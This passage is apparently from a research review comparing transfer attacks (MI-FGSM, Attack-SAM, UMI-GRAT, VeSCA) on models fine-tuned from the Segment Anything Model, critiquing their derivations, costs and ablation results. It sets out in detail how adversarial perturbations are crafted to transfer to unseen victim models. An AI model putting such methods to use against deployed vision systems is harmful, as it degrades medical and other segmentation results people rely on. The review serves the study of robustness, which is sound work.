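Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They ran both kinds of attack on the shadow detector. Attack-SAM, which targets the predicted masks, raised the detector's balanced error rate from 1.01 to 1.43. Plain MI-FGSM, applied to the distance between embeddings in SAM's encoder, raised it to 3.01, an increase nearly five times as large. Qin and colleagues conclude that attacks computed on the whole of SAM overfit to it.

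I don't think this comparison is strong evidence on its own. Even an error rate of 3.01 is close to perfect on a scale where 50 is chance. Xia and colleagues report 1.43 for their shadow detector on the same dataset without an attack, so the clean scores in the two papers differ by as much as Attack-SAM's entire effect. The two attacks also differ in more than their target, because MI-FGSM uses momentum and the published Attack-SAM does not. Qin and colleagues also don't say in their main text how many prompts they used for Attack-SAM, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the number of prompts changed the remaining overlap more than fourfold.

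Their results on two other models test the explanation better. Attack-SAM did about half as much damage as the encoder attack, MI-FGSM, on Grounded SAM, which keeps SAM's decoder, and about three-fifths as much on SAM-Road, which has none of it. If retrained decoders were the main reason Attack-SAM transfers badly, it should have come closer to MI-FGSM on Grounded SAM than on SAM-Road. The two models are scored differently, so I would not read much into the exact fractions, but a changed decoder cannot be the whole explanation. Overfitting to prompts probably matters as well, since Grounded SAM gets its boxes from a separate detector and Attack-SAM normally optimises for points.

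An attack on masks is also partly an attack on the encoder, because a perturbation can change SAM's masks only by changing the embedding. Attack-SAM affects SAM-Road, which has entirely new decoders, so some of the change in the embedding evidently carries over to that model.

### When the embedding moves but the mask does not

Attacking the encoder also has a weakness, because a large change in the embedding does not always change the victim's mask. Suppose a decoder uses two features at each position and marks the position as shadow if the first is positive, giving the second no weight. A position with embedding (2, 1) is then marked as shadow. An attack that maximises distance would move this embedding to (2, 6), a change of 5 that has no effect on the mask, rather than to (−1, 1), a change of only 3 that removes the position from the mask.

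Real decoders are more complicated, but the attacker still cannot see which features a retrained decoder relies on. The attacker might get some guidance from SAM's own decoder if the developers started from its weights, as they did for SAMed and SAM-Adapter.

An attack can also affect SAM and a fine-tuned model differently before the decoder runs. Xia and colleagues measured how far MI-FGSM moved the embeddings of SAM and of the fine-tuned models. With the medical and shadow models, it moved SAM's embedding a long way and the fine-tuned model's much less. With the camouflage model, whose images resemble SAM's training photographs, it moved the fine-tuned model's embedding nearly as far as SAM's.

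These distances did not predict the damage well. The medical model's Dice score fell by half, from 81.88 to 40.83, although its embedding moved relatively little. The shadow model's error rate rose only from 1.43 to 4.31. Different decoders could explain this, but so could the different tasks and scores. To separate these explanations, someone would have to move a victim's embedding by the same distance in several directions and compare the masks.

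A retrained decoder is less of an obstacle for attacks that pull the embedding towards that of another image. If the victim's encoder gave both images exactly the same embedding, the victim's decoder would output the second image's mask for the altered image, however its developers had trained it. In practice the match is only approximate, and the attacker makes it on SAM's encoder rather than the victim's. Zheng and colleagues tested this approach on the three sizes of SAM, and Lu and colleagues added FastSAM, a faster model trained on 2% of SA-1B. Neither group tested it on a model fine-tuned from SAM. Lu and colleagues also tried it on SEEM, a promptable model trained on labelled categories, and it failed. Croce and Hein's universal pushing attack caused only mild damage to SEEM. Both groups that tested SEEM attribute their results to the difference between its features and SAM's, so an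 attack's success on a fine-tuned model may depend more on how much fine-tuning changed the encoder than on which way the attacker moves the embedding.

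## How does the UMI-GRAT attack allow for weights changed by fine-tuning?

Xia and colleagues designed UMI-GRAT (universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack) to account for the changes that fine-tuning makes inside SAM's encoder. The method extends MI-FGSM with two parts. The gradient robust loss adds random noise to the quantity the attacker maximises, so that the perturbation depends less on SAM's exact gradients. The universal meta-initialisation is a starting perturbation that the attacker learns in advance from ordinary photographs.

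### Why the best step on SAM may be wrong for the victim

For example, suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of three inputs. The surrogate's weights are (3, −1, 0.5), and fine-tuning changes them to (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the victim. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so if each input can change by at most ε, the best step moves each one by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

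| Input | Surrogate's weight | Victim's weight | Surrogate's best step | Its effect on the victim | Effect of the victim's own best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | +ε | +2.5ε | +2.5ε |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | −ε | −0.5ε | +0.5ε |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | +ε | +0.5ε | +0.5ε |
| Total | | | | +2.5ε | +3.5ε |

The step computed on the surrogate moves the victim's output by 2.5ε, about 71% of the 3.5ε that a step computed from the victim's own gradient would have achieved. The entire shortfall comes from the second input, whose weight changed sign. The first weight also changed, from 3 to 2.5, but this added nothing to the shortfall because a sign step depends only on the signs of the weights. When a weight changes sign, the shortfall is 2ε times the size of that weight in the victim, because the attacker forgoes the gain from that input and also pushes the output the wrong way.

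*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats the loss as linear close to the input and derives a general upper bound on how effective a transferred attack can be. The bound depends on the size of the victim's gradients and how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them. In the example above, the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights is 0.87. If the budget limited the overall length of the step instead of the change to each input, exactly 87% of the effect would survive. Experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware confirmed that alignment matters, though the surrogates were trained on the same task as the victim.

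A real encoder is a long chain of layers, and Xia and colleagues write down what happens to the gradient along it. They divide the encoder into $m$ modules, each of which takes the previous module's output as its input. Let $F_i$ be the gradient of module $i$ in SAM, and let $H_i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to that gradient. Their Proposition 1 is then

$$\Delta\delta_\tau - \Delta\delta_s = \nabla L(y_\tau^m) \cdot \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} (F_i + H_i) \; - \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} F_i \right)$$

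Here $\Delta\delta_\tau$ is the update that an attacker would make with the victim's gradient, and $\Delta\delta_s$ is the update that SAM's gradient gives. The factor $\nabla L(y_\tau^m)$ describes how the loss responds to the victim's final features. In words, the attacker's step is off by the difference between two products, one of the fine-tuned modules' gradients and one of the original modules' gradients. With two modules the bracket becomes

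$$(F_2 + H_2)(F_1 + H_1) - F_2 F_1 = F_2 H_1 + H_2 F_1 + H_2 H_1$$

so a change in either module disturbs the whole gradient, and the two changes also multiply each other.

The proposition is an identity that follows from the chain rule and would hold for any two encoders with the same layout. It shows that the two updates generally differ once fine-tuning has changed the modules, but it doesn't limit how much they differ. For example, suppose each of twelve modules were a single number. If fine-tuning raised all twelve by 5%, the overall gradient would rise by 80%. If it raised six by 5% and lowered the other six by 5%, the overall gradient would fall by only 1.5%.

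The size of the difference also poorly predicts how much less damage the attack does to the victim. If the victim's weights in the linear example were (6, −2, 1), they would be further from the surrogate's weights than (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) is, but every sign would match, so the best step against the surrogate would also be the best step against the victim.

The formula also leaves out one source of error in a real attack. Xia and colleagues evaluate SAM's gradients at the features that the victim computes, but a real attacker runs the image through SAM, whose features diverge from the victim's after the first module that fine-tuning changed.

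### The gradient robust loss

The attacker does not know the changes $H_i$. Xia and colleagues put Gaussian noise in their place, multiplying each module's gradient by random numbers and adding the result to the original. They then turn this into a loss that the attacker can compute from SAM's features:

$$L_{GR} = \left\lVert \, d_m + \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \xi_i \, d_i \, \right\rVert_p$$

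- $d_m$ is the difference between the embeddings of the altered image and the clean one. On its own it gives the ordinary loss from the previous attacks on the encoder.
- $d_i$ is the same difference measured earlier, after module $i$.
- $\xi_i$ is the random noise. (The paper writes it as ε, which clashes with the budget.)
- The factor $1/(m-1)$ averages the earlier differences, so that they don't swamp the final one in a deep encoder.
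- The bars turn the whole list into one number. With $p = 1$ they add up the absolute values.

Suppose there is one earlier module and each list has two entries. The final difference is (4, −1) and the earlier one is (2, 6). If the noise is (0.5, −0.5), the noisy term is (1, −3), the sum is (5, −4) and the loss is 9, compared with 5 without noise. Raising the earlier difference from 2 to 3 would increase the loss by 0.5. If the noise were (−0.5, −0.5), the same change would reduce the loss by 0.5. A perturbation that achieves a high loss over ten steps, each with different noise, can't depend on one exact version of the gradient.

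The derivation of this loss is loose. If the gradients of two modules are the numbers 2 and 3, multiplying in the noise gives $6(1+\xi_1)(1+\xi_2)$, and dropping the product of the two noises leaves $6 + 6\xi_1 + 6\xi_2$. The paper's simplified formula gives $6 + \xi_1 + 2\xi_2$, because it keeps only the gradients of the modules before the noisy one. The noise therefore has to represent everything in the encoder after those modules, not just the change in one module.

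The loss might also work for a reason unrelated to fine-tuning. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is the squared Euclidean length, its average over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L] = \lVert d_m \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2$$

On average, then, the attacker gains by moving the features inside the encoder as well as the final embedding. If fine-tuned models respond to those inner features much as SAM does, moving them would help the attack transfer even if the noise looked nothing like a fine-tuning update. An attack on the fixed sum above, without any noise, would separate the two explanations, but Xia and colleagues did not test one. They did compare their method with ILPD, an existing attack on intermediate features. On the CT model, ILPD left a Dice score of 33.65, whereas MI-FGSM with the gradient robust loss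 left 6.34. This shows that not every attack on inner features does as well, but ILPD works quite differently from an attack on the fixed sum.

There is little reason to expect Gaussian noise to resemble a real update. The LoRA corrections that Zhang and Liu make to the CT model have rank 4, so each can alter a layer's output in at most four independent directions out of 768. Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction has no such limit. The comparison isn't quite direct, since a small change to the query projection alters how every patch attends to the others and can spread widely through the block's gradient. Xia and colleagues could have measured the resemblance, because they had both SAM's weights and the victims', but they report neither that nor the mean and variance of the noise they used.

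### The universal meta-initialisation

UMI-GRAT starts from a universal perturbation, whereas MI-FGSM normally starts from the clean image. Xia and colleagues say this perturbation captures an "intrinsic vulnerability" of SAM that remains after fine-tuning.

Xia and colleagues want the pattern to meet two goals. Like any universal perturbation, it should push SAM's embedding past a set distance on as many images as possible. It should also be a good starting point, so that a few further steps on SAM produce a strong attack on the fine-tuned model. The attacker can't train for the second goal directly because they have neither the fine-tuned model nor its images. The method therefore uses SAM in place of the fine-tuned models, assuming SAM roughly represents their average, and natural photographs in place of their images.

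To pursue both goals together, they use Reptile, a method for finding good starting weights for a neural network, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). Reptile trains the network on one task for several steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained ones, and repeats this with another task. In an example from Nichol and colleagues, each task is to learn a sine wave of random height and phase from ten sample points. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained to fit the average learns nothing useful. A network trained with Reptile also outputs values near zero at first, but it closely fits a new wave after 32 training steps.

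In UMI-GRAT the perturbation $\delta$ takes the place of the network's weights, and the two goals take the place of the tasks:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{2} \left[ (\tilde\delta_1 - \delta) + (\tilde\delta_2 - \delta) \right]$$

Here $\tilde\delta_1$ is the pattern after five gradient-sign steps that increase the embedding distance, and $\tilde\delta_2$ is the pattern after the smallest change that pushes the distance past the threshold. Xia and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1, which makes the new pattern the average of the two. For example, if $\tilde\delta_1$ adds 8 to a pixel and $\tilde\delta_2$ adds 5, the new pattern adds 6.5.

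The theory behind Reptile only partly supports this use. Nichol and colleagues show that with one step per task, Reptile is the same as ordinary training on the average loss, but taking several steps adds a term to the update that raises the inner product between gradients from different batches within the same task. When that inner product is positive, a step that helps on one batch also helps on another. Xia and colleagues cite this property as a way to align the gradients of their two goals, but the proof concerns batches within one task. It also assumes small, ordinary gradient steps, whereas UMI-GRAT takes sign steps and clips the result to the budget.

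This training uses only SAM's gradients, so it doesn't test whether the vulnerability survives fine-tuning. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which studies speech recognition, defines a "fundamental" perturbation as one whose effect on the base model persists after fine-tuning. To favour such perturbations, it starts with the base model's gradient and gradually mixes in the fine-tuned model's until the two have equal weight. This method suits a defender, because it needs access to the fine-tuned model. An attacker could approximate it by fine-tuning a few copies of SAM on public data and averaging their gradients with SAM's.

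Learning the pattern takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues used the ViT-H encoder and made seven passes over 20,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. With five steps per image in each pass, the first goal alone requires 700,000 gradient computations. But the attacker does this only once and can reuse the pattern against any number of images and victim models.

The attacker then adapts the pattern to the new image with one gradient-sign step of size 4. The loss is the distance between the mean of the image's embedding and the mean embedding of natural photographs. The step is meant to bring SAM's embedding of, say, a CT scan closer to that of a photograph, so that a pattern learned on photographs works better on the scan. As printed, the algorithm moves along the gradient of this distance, which would increase the distance, so a minus sign is probably missing.

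After clipping the adapted pattern to the budget, the attacker takes ten steps of size 2 with the gradient robust loss. The starting pattern doesn't limit where these steps can end, because a pixel that starts at the upper limit of the budget, +10, can still reach −10 by the tenth step.

Once the pattern has been computed, UMI-GRAT is almost as fast as MI-FGSM, taking 0.36 seconds per image instead of 0.32. The noisy loss reuses features that SAM has to compute anyway, and each step needs only one copy of the image. PGN, which samples eight nearby images at every step to find a flatter peak in the loss, takes 3.96 seconds. In their own timing tests, Qin and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds for UMI-GRAT and 0.37 for MI-FGSM, with spreads of 0.12 and 0.14.

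### What each part contributes

Xia and colleagues added the two parts to MI-FGSM separately and then together. The camouflage results are for COD10K, a collection of 5,066 images of hidden animals and objects.

| Attack | CT Dice | CT Hausdorff distance | Shadow BER | Camouflage structure measure | Camouflage MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.214 |
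| With the initialisation | 37.54 | 70.13 | 4.72 | 0.361 | 0.247 |
| With the gradient robust loss | 6.34 | 100.52 | 8.07 | 0.369 | 0.218 |
| With both | 5.22 | 111.87 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.248 |

On CT scans, the loss accounts for 97% of the fall in Dice between MI-FGSM and the full attack. It had already brought Dice down to 6.34, so adding the initialisation could lower it only a little further.

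The camouflage model shows the opposite pattern. The initialisation raised the mean absolute error by 0.033, while the loss raised it by only 0.004. Xia and colleagues attribute this to how much each victim model differs from SAM. The camouflage images are natural photographs, so SAM's gradients need little correction and a weakness learned from photographs transfers well. CT scans differ greatly from SAM's training data, so correcting the gradients matters more.

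The shadow results fit this explanation less well. The initialisation alone raised the error rate by 0.41 and the loss alone raised it by 3.76, but together they raised it by 8.15, almost twice the sum. Xia and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict that the initialisation would help so much more when combined with the loss, especially on a task they consider far from SAM's own.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. The initialisation on its own added 0.41 to the shadow error. That isn't far above 0.26, the standard deviation of MI-FGSM's shadow error in a separate test with five random seeds on a subset of the images. The full attack's advantage over MI-FGSM is too large to be explained by chance. Over the five seeds, it reduced the average Dice on CT scans to 2.01, compared with 31.35 for MI-FGSM, and raised the shadow error to 10.10, compared with 3.05. The standard deviations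 of these four scores were all 1.11 or less.

Replacing MI-FGSM with PGN as the base attack gives a partial check on the pattern.

| Attack | CT Dice | Shadow BER | Camouflage MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.230 |
| With the initialisation | 41.13 | 6.46 | 0.277 |
| With the gradient robust loss | 15.51 | 10.36 | 0.241 |
| With both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.262 |

As before, the loss matters most on CT scans and the initialisation matters most on camouflage, where adding the loss to the initialisation slightly weakened the attack. The two parts also reinforce each other on shadows again, and this time the effect is large. But the same combination reached only 16.41 in the five-seed test, so its size depends heavily on which images the researchers use.

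Qin and colleagues used the learned pattern as a starting point for their own attack, VeSCA, which then raised the shadow error to 10.763. Starting instead by pulling the features towards the average of just 40 SA-1B images raised it to 11.517. Versions that relied on rotating, shuffling or otherwise altering the image reached only 5.2 to 6.3. A good starting point therefore seems valuable on this task, but the attacker may not need 20,000 images and Reptile to get one.

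The ablation doesn't show which feature of the initialisation is responsible, because it tests the learned pattern and the adaptation step together and includes no comparison with an ordinary universal perturbation or a random start. The pattern also came from ViT-H, while the CT model uses ViT-B, which could partly explain why the initialisation had little effect there.

### Do SAM and the victim respond more alike?

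Xia and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that their method narrows the gap between SAM and a fine-tuned model. They attacked SAM and the CT model separately, using each model's own gradients, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations. The perturbations were more similar with the gradient robust loss than with MI-FGSM or ILPD, as we would expect if the loss made the attack less sensitive to SAM's exact weights.

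However, similarity alone is a weak test, because an attack that added the same stripes regardless of the model would produce identical perturbations, with a similarity of 1. The result is persuasive only because the same loss also greatly worsens the CT model's performance. Xia and colleagues ran this comparison only on CT scans, so it doesn't show whether similarity rises less on camouflage, where the loss hardly helped.

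Xia and colleagues' second analysis compares how far the two attacks move the embeddings of SAM and all three victims. MI-FGSM was much weaker on the CT and shadow models than on SAM, while UMI-GRAT was only slightly weaker. Neither attack weakened much on the camouflage model. The loss function therefore brought its largest gains on the victims where MI-FGSM had weakened most, which is the best evidence for their explanation. But the analysis uses the complete attack, so it can't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the starting pattern.

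### Gains where nobody changed the encoder

If UMI-GRAT worked only by allowing for changed weights, it should have no advantage over MI-FGSM on an encoder that fine-tuning did not change, because every $H_i$ in Proposition 1 would be zero and MI-FGSM would already follow the right gradient.

Two results suggest otherwise. When Xia and colleagues attacked the public ViT-H version of SAM with its own gradients, MI-FGSM reduced mean intersection over union to 6.51% and UMI-GRAT reduced it to 2.25%. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on Grounded SAM, which keeps SAM's encoder as released, MI-FGSM lowered mean average precision from 51.3% to 42.1% and UMI-GRAT lowered it to 32.8%. The Grounded SAM result is harder to interpret because its separate detector also receives the altered image and Qin and colleagues don't give the surrogate's size.

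The advantage on an unchanged encoder could come from the starting pattern, which gives the attack a head start before its ten steps begin, or from the noisy loss's effect on features inside the encoder. Neither test separates the two. The gap on SAM itself is only about four points, compared with 36 Dice points on the CT model, so the attack could still have a large benefit specific to fine-tuned weights.

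## How does the VeSCA attack search a region of perturbations?

UMI-GRAT produces a single perturbation for each image, while VeSCA (vertex-refining simplicial complex attack) searches for a region of perturbations that disrupt SAM's encoder and picks one at random. Qin and colleagues expect a perturbation from such a region to remain more effective after fine-tuning than one from a narrow peak.

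### Why a broad region might transfer better

Suppose an attacker varies a perturbation along a single line and measures how much it disrupts SAM at each point. The disruption is severe on a narrow peak from 2.9 to 3.1 and on a broad plateau from 6 to 8. If fine-tuning shifts both up by 0.5, the perturbation at 3 stops working because the peak now runs from 3.4 to 3.6, but the one at 7 still works because the plateau now runs from 6.5 to 8.5. An attack designed only to raise the loss on SAM may end up on the peak.

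The hypothesis that different models share such regions comes from an experiment on handwritten digits. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a classifier. If each direction must keep at least a fraction α of the effect of a step along the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² directions, or 25 when α = 0.2. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random perturbations within the space that the directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues argue that regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap.

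The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Only 2 of 15 directions transferred, although random perturbations still fooled the victim 63% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails. They marked two pixels in each image so that the product of the two pixel values revealed the digit. A quadratic model can use this cue, but a linear model cannot. Both models were easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other. A model fine-tuned to use a cue that SAM does not use might likewise have weaknesses that an attacker cannot find on SAM.

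In these experiments the surrogate and the victim always had the same task. Qin and colleagues assume that the overlap extends to models fine-tuned from SAM for other tasks, but they do not measure how many directions the models share.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) gives more recent evidence, also from image classifiers, for preferring broad regions. Existing attacks reached sharp peaks on the surrogate model that collapsed on the victim models. The paper's attack reached a flatter plateau that stayed high across architectures, and raised the average success rate from 22.52% to 39.28%. However, the attack also ties perturbations to the structure of natural data, so flatness may not explain the whole gain.

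### Mixing perturbations within the budget

Qin and colleagues build their region from simplices. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few points, called its vertices, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Three vertices A, B and C give a triangle. The weights (1, 0, 0) give A, (½, ½, 0) give the midpoint of the side AB, and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) give the centre. Four vertices give a tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices. These can share vertices, as two triangles with a common side do, but VeSCA's do not.

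In VeSCA, each vertex is an altered copy of the image. A simplex with $M$ vertices $x_1, \dots, x_M$ is

$$S = \left\{ \sum_{m=1}^{M} \omega_m x_m \; : \; \omega_m \ge 0, \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \omega_m = 1 \right\}$$

Suppose three perturbations change the same pixel by +10, −10 and +4, all within a budget of 10. Mixing them with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 changes the pixel by 5 − 3 + 0.8 = 2.8. No mixture with these weights can exceed the budget, because the change is at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. If every vertex stays within the budget, so does every image in the simplex.

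Mixing also weakens the perturbation, since the example uses only 2.8 of the 10 that the budget allows. If four vertices each changed a pixel by +10 or −10 at random, their centre would change it by only 3.75 on average. A wide simplex therefore tends to contain weaker perturbations, unless its vertices change most pixels in the same direction.

### Building the region

VeSCA finds the first vertex with ten steps of MI-FGSM, using an objective with two terms:

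$$\max_{\delta \in B_\epsilon} \; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \rVert_1 \; - \; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \bar{z} \rVert_1$$

Here $\phi$ is SAM's image encoder and $\bar{z}$ is the mean embedding of 40 random images from SA-1B, SAM's training set. The first term pushes the embedding away from its clean value. The second pulls it towards $\bar{z}$, a step Qin and colleagues call domain re-adaptation. They argue that SAM's gradients guide the attack poorly on images unlike its training data, so the attack should bring the image's features closer to those of that data.

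When the two terms are combined, the pull dominates. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 2 for the clean image and 5 for the mean. Its contribution to the objective starts at 0 − 3 = −3, rises to 3 as the entry moves from 2 to 5, and stays at 3 beyond that. If the entry moves below 2, its contribution stays at −3. Adding the push therefore doubles the reward for moving towards the mean and removes the penalty for overshooting it, but gives no net reward for moving the other way.

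This makes the first vertex similar to the pulling attacks by Zheng and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. Xia and colleagues also use a mean embedding of photographs in UMI-GRAT, but for only one step.

VeSCA then makes three more starting vertices from the first. It cuts the altered image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, rotates each patch by a random angle and reassembles them. At SAM's input size, each patch measures 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as the patches SAM's encoder uses. The rotation is meant to disrupt the spatial relations between patches that the encoder relies on. Each of the four starting vertices begins a separate simplex.

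Every simplex gains three more vertices, one at a time. A new vertex starts at the centre of the existing ones, which stay fixed, and moves for ten steps to increase

$$\frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} L\big(\phi(x_h), \phi(x)\big) \; + \; \lambda \log V(S)$$

The images $x_h$ are $H$ random mixtures of the simplex's vertices, including the new one, and $L$ is the distance between embeddings. The first term favours a simplex whose typical points disrupt SAM over one with a single strong vertex. $V(S)$ is the simplex's volume, which the attacker can calculate from the distances between its vertices, just as a triangle's area can be calculated from its side lengths. Without the volume term, the vertices could all end up close together. VeSCA omits this term for each simplex's second vertex, when the simplex is only a line segment.

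The logarithm limits the reward for a larger simplex, since doubling every edge of a tetrahedron multiplies its volume by eight but adds only about 2.1 to the logarithm. Qin and colleagues also scale the weight λ, which has a base value of 0.1, by the size of the simplex before the new vertex joins it. This objective has no term that draws vertices towards SA-1B, so domain re-adaptation affects the later vertices only through their starting points.

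The finished complex has four simplices with four vertices each. VeSCA produces the final image by drawing a random point from this complex, with every set of mixing weights equally likely.

The vertex-by-vertex construction comes from *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021), where each point is a complete set of network weights rather than an image. They found regions with at least ten dimensions in which all 25 sampled networks exceeded 98% accuracy on the training data. Averaging the predictions of many such networks was more accurate than averaging those of independently trained networks. VeSCA submits only one image to the victim, so there are no predictions to average, although Qin and colleagues say their complex approximates this kind of averaging and so guarantees better performance.

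### Does the final image stay within the budget?

Qin and colleagues' objective requires every simplex to stay within the budget, but the algorithm in their supplement has no step that enforces this. A new vertex starts at the centre of vertices that may already use the full budget, then takes ten steps of size 1. A pixel that starts at +10 could therefore end at +20. Patch rotation could cause larger violations because the printed formula rotates the altered image rather than only the perturbation. Pixels in a patch with a sharp edge between dark and light could then change by far more than 10.

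Clipping each vertex would solve both problems, and the paper may have left that step out of its description. The code would show whether the experiments clipped the images, but the front page of Seveone's repository gave no details in February 2026. If they did not, VeSCA's scores came from larger perturbations than the competing attacks were allowed.

### How much computation it takes

VeSCA optimises 13 of its 16 vertices, since the other three are rotated copies. Each takes ten steps, for a total of 130. In the 120 steps after the first vertex, it also averages over several mixtures. With six mixtures, which gave the best results in the supplement, VeSCA computes about 730 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM and eleven for UMI-GRAT once its starting pattern is ready.

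Qin and colleagues report that VeSCA takes 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.37 for MI-FGSM and 3.12 for BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. They suggest optimising the four simplices on separate graphics cards, and the reported time appears to be per card. But one simplex and the first vertex need 190 gradient computations, or about seven seconds at MI-FGSM's speed, though processing the six mixtures together would save some time. The paper gives its timings "per image-iteration" without defining the term, so 1.07 seconds may cover only part of the attack.

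UMI-GRAT's pattern takes 700,000 or more gradient computations to prepare, so an attacker starting from nothing would do less computation with VeSCA for up to about 970 images, and less with UMI-GRAT for more images than that. An attacker who obtained a ready-made pattern would skip this preparation.

### Which parts raise the error?

Qin and colleagues tested the parts of VeSCA on the shadow detector, where a higher balanced error rate means a stronger attack. The table also includes their results for other attacks on the same dataset.

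| Attack | Region search? | Shadow BER |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.01 |
| MI-FGSM | No | 3.01 |
| BSR | No | 4.99 |
| UMI-GRAT | No | 11.96 |
| VeSCA with older image transformations | Yes | 5.23 |
| VeSCA with BSR's transformations | Yes | 6.01 |
| VeSCA with patch rotation | Yes | 6.26 |
| VeSCA with UMI-GRAT's initialisation | Yes | 10.76 |
| VeSCA with domain re-adaptation | Yes | 11.52 |
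| Full VeSCA | Yes | 13.23 |

Removing domain re-adaptation weakens VeSCA most, lowering the error from 13.23 to 6.26 and eliminating 68% of its gain over MI-FGSM. Removing patch rotation lowers the error only to 11.52. This smaller difference is uncertain because Qin and colleagues describe the 11.52 version in one place as using BSR's transformations and in another as using basic MI-FGSM.

They also give no spread for these scores. In Xia and colleagues' tests with five random seeds, the standard deviations on shadows reached about one point. The 1.71 points from patch rotation and VeSCA's 1.27-point lead over UMI-GRAT could therefore be partly due to chance, but the effect of re-adaptation is too large for chance to explain. The tuning on this dataset also favours the full method.

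Attacks that need less computation may do as well. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, UMI-GRAT combined with ILPD, the attack on intermediate features, raised the shadow error to 15.56 in only ten steps. This doesn't establish that the combination is stronger than VeSCA, because the two papers' detectors perform slightly differently even without an attack.

### Why might 40 photographs be enough?

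Qin and colleagues varied the number of SA-1B images used to compute the mean embedding from 20 to 200 and repeated each test five times with different random images. The results stabilised with more than 40 images and stayed higher than those of the rival attacks.

Averaging would produce roughly that result. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images. A mean of 40 embeddings has about 16% of the spread of a single embedding and a mean of 200 has about 7%, so adding more images hardly changes the target.

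The test does not show that the target has to come from SAM's training data, because Qin and colleagues did not compare it with the mean embedding of other photographs, the mean embedding of shadow images, or the embedding of one unrelated picture. Any of these might work if the benefit comes from giving the attack a consistent direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that pulling transfers well because a real image's features are meaningful in both models. That explanation may not apply here, since the average of 40 embeddings may not resemble the embedding of any real image.

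Domain re-adaptation should help less on camouflage images, because they already resemble SAM's training photographs. VeSCA's lead over the next-best attack is smaller on camouflage images than on other tasks, but Qin and colleagues ran the ablation only on shadows, so they cannot attribute the smaller lead to re-adaptation.

### Does the region itself help?

The comparison with ten-step attacks is not enough to answer this, because VeSCA does about 70 times as much computation per image. A fair test would optimize a single perturbation with the same objective and a similar amount of computation. A simpler test would use VeSCA's first vertex as the attack, since it already includes domain re-adaptation and takes only ten steps. Qin and colleagues report neither result.

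The closest comparison in the results is between BSR alone, with an error of 4.99, and VeSCA with BSR's transformations, with an error of 6.01. The region search raised the error by about one point but required extra computation.

The comparison is more favourable to VeSCA's region search when both attacks start from UMI-GRAT's initialisation. Xia and colleagues combined that initialisation with MI-FGSM and reached a shadow error of only 4.72, while VeSCA's search reached 10.76 from the same starting pattern. The scores come from different papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search can gain much more than MI-FGSM from a good starting point. However, the gain may come from extra steps rather than from the region, and UMI-GRAT itself reaches 11.96 from that pattern with ten steps and a noisy loss.

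Modelling a region does not by itself make an attack effective. *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (2022) introduced an attack that describes its region with normal distributions instead of simplices. Qin and colleagues, who call this attack MANDA, measured its shadow error at 4.26, far below that of UMI-GRAT, which optimises a single perturbation.

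Qin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of region by measuring how much each attack's effect differed between the centre of its region and five random points. VeSCA's largest gap was about 11%, on a small camouflage dataset, and most of the others were below 10%. Its gaps were smaller than MANDA's on every task, so they conclude that VeSCA finds a flatter region.

A small gap is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. If all four vertices of a simplex were in almost the same place, the gap would be close to zero because the region was tiny. Qin and colleagues do not report the volumes of their simplices or compare them with the spread of MANDA's samples. They also call the gap a "performance decline rate", which suggests that random points did worse than the centre. If so, an attacker would do better to submit the centre. The same is true in the plateau example, where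 the centre always works after the shift of 0.5, but a random point from the original plateau works only 75% of the time.

In the supplement, Qin and colleagues varied individual settings, which tests the effect of the region's size more directly. The error rose as they increased the volume weight to 0.1, which is some evidence that spreading the vertices apart helps. It also rose as they added vertices to each simplex, up to five, but each new vertex also added ten optimisation steps.

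Adding simplices strengthened the attack up to four or five, then slowly weakened it. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger complex takes random samples further from SAM's training data. But they optimise each simplex independently, so adding more should not move the existing ones. The growing share of simplices that start from rotated copies could explain a rise or a fall in the attack's strength, but not a rise followed by a fall.

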